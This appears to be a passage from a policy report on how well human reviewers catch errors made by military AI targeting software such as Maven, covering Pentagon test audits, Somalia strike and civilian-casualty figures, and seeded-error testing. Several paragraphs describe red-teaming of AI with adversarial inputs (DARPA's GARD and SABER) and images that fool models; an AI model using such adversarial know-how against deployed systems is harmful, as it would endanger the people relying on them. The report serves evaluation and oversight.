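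DOT&E expects surveys to play a large part in judging how well people work with new software, and says they are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. A survey can show that reviewers feel rushed, but reviewers can't report errors they didn't notice. Formal tests also have weaknesses. DOT&E judged the testing in 26 programme evaluations and found it fully adequate in 16. Its reasons for marking the others down included too little data for rigorous analysis.

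The 18th Airborne Corps's tank-identification figures, given earlier, cover the analyst alone and the software alone, but not an analyst who sees the software's label on the screen.

Some defence programmes deliberately attack AI, which engineers call red-teaming. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds the Pentagon's experimental research, ran the GARD programme, which produced public software for testing models against adversarial inputs. Its more recent SABER programme aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems and assesses how well they hold up. The Responsible AI Division, the office that had filled three of its ten posts, leads the Pentagon's red-teaming of frontier AI (the most capable general models), according to its chief's biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation.

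None of these public audits, test reports or research programmes appears to have measured how many errors caused by an opponent human reviewers catch. Red teams could supply part of the answer with little extra work by putting the pictures that fool the model into a copy of the review queue and seeing which ones analysts correct.

*The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes a section of Congress's annual defence bill that requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track and evaluate the performance of their AI, including its efficacy and safety. Toh calls the framework threadbare compared with the previous administration's guidance, and warns that it could become a box-ticking exercise unless agencies turn its general wording into specific requirements. An agency could comply by testing its software without ever testing its reviewers. One specific requirement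 would be a catch rate on seeded errors, reported with its uncertainty interval and the number of false alarms.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia as a substitute

Lacking test results, outsiders have looked at what happened after the US military introduced AI. Shabibi's analysis of Somalia, mentioned earlier, compares the two years before Maven arrived at an American base there in December 2017 with the two years after. It also appeared in the Intercept in November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The strike and casualty figures come from Airwars, which has tracked reported American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results.

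| Measure | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the extra deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with numbers this small, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

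Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, because finding more targets faster was one of its purposes. But other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

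The longer record also suggests that policy strongly influenced the number of strikes. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 48 strikes in President Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 in President Biden's four years. Strikes in Somalia fell sharply under Biden while the US military was expanding its use of Maven elsewhere.

Shabibi did not claim that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and he thinks it is almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. The comparison is strong evidence that civilian deaths did not fall after Maven arrived, but it cannot show whether they would have been lower or higher without Maven.

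A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and the Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply had no casualty figures. The article included no response from the Pentagon. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command maintained in early 2020 that its strikes in Somalia over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. But internal documents showed that the command was tracking seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019.

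The count of civilian deaths depends heavily on who makes it. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 across the whole campaign, while US forces have confirmed five. Airwars relies largely on local reports, and counts an incident as fairly supported when at least two credible sources report it and US forces probably or certainly acted nearby. Journalists may never hear of some incidents in remote areas, and some local claims may be false.

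Even a perfect count of civilian deaths would be a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors, because it includes the errors they missed and leaves out the ones they stopped. Suppose one service reviews 100 proposed targets, ten of them wrong, and catches eight of the wrong ones. Another reviews 1,000, of which 100 are wrong, and catches 90. The second service's reviewers are better, catching 90 per cent of errors against 80, but its forces strike ten wrong targets while the first service's strike two. A count of deaths would therefore rank the two teams in the wrong order.

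Many reviewer errors also harm no civilians. A strike on a plywood launcher in an empty field wastes a missile, and a reviewer who rejects a real launcher may leave soldiers in danger without causing any civilian deaths. Civilians can also die when the software and its reviewer have both identified an object correctly. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, later told NPR that he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If his account is true, the fatal mistake was about who was in the vehicle, and a reviewer who checked only whether the software had correctly detected a vehicle would not have caught it.

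Investigations of individual strikes would be more useful to a service than national totals if it recorded what the software proposed, what each reviewer saw and how long they spent. Each confirmed wrong strike would then be an error known to have passed review. The test team could remove the outcome from the file, give the file to reviewers who had not worked on the case, and see whether they would also approve the strike.
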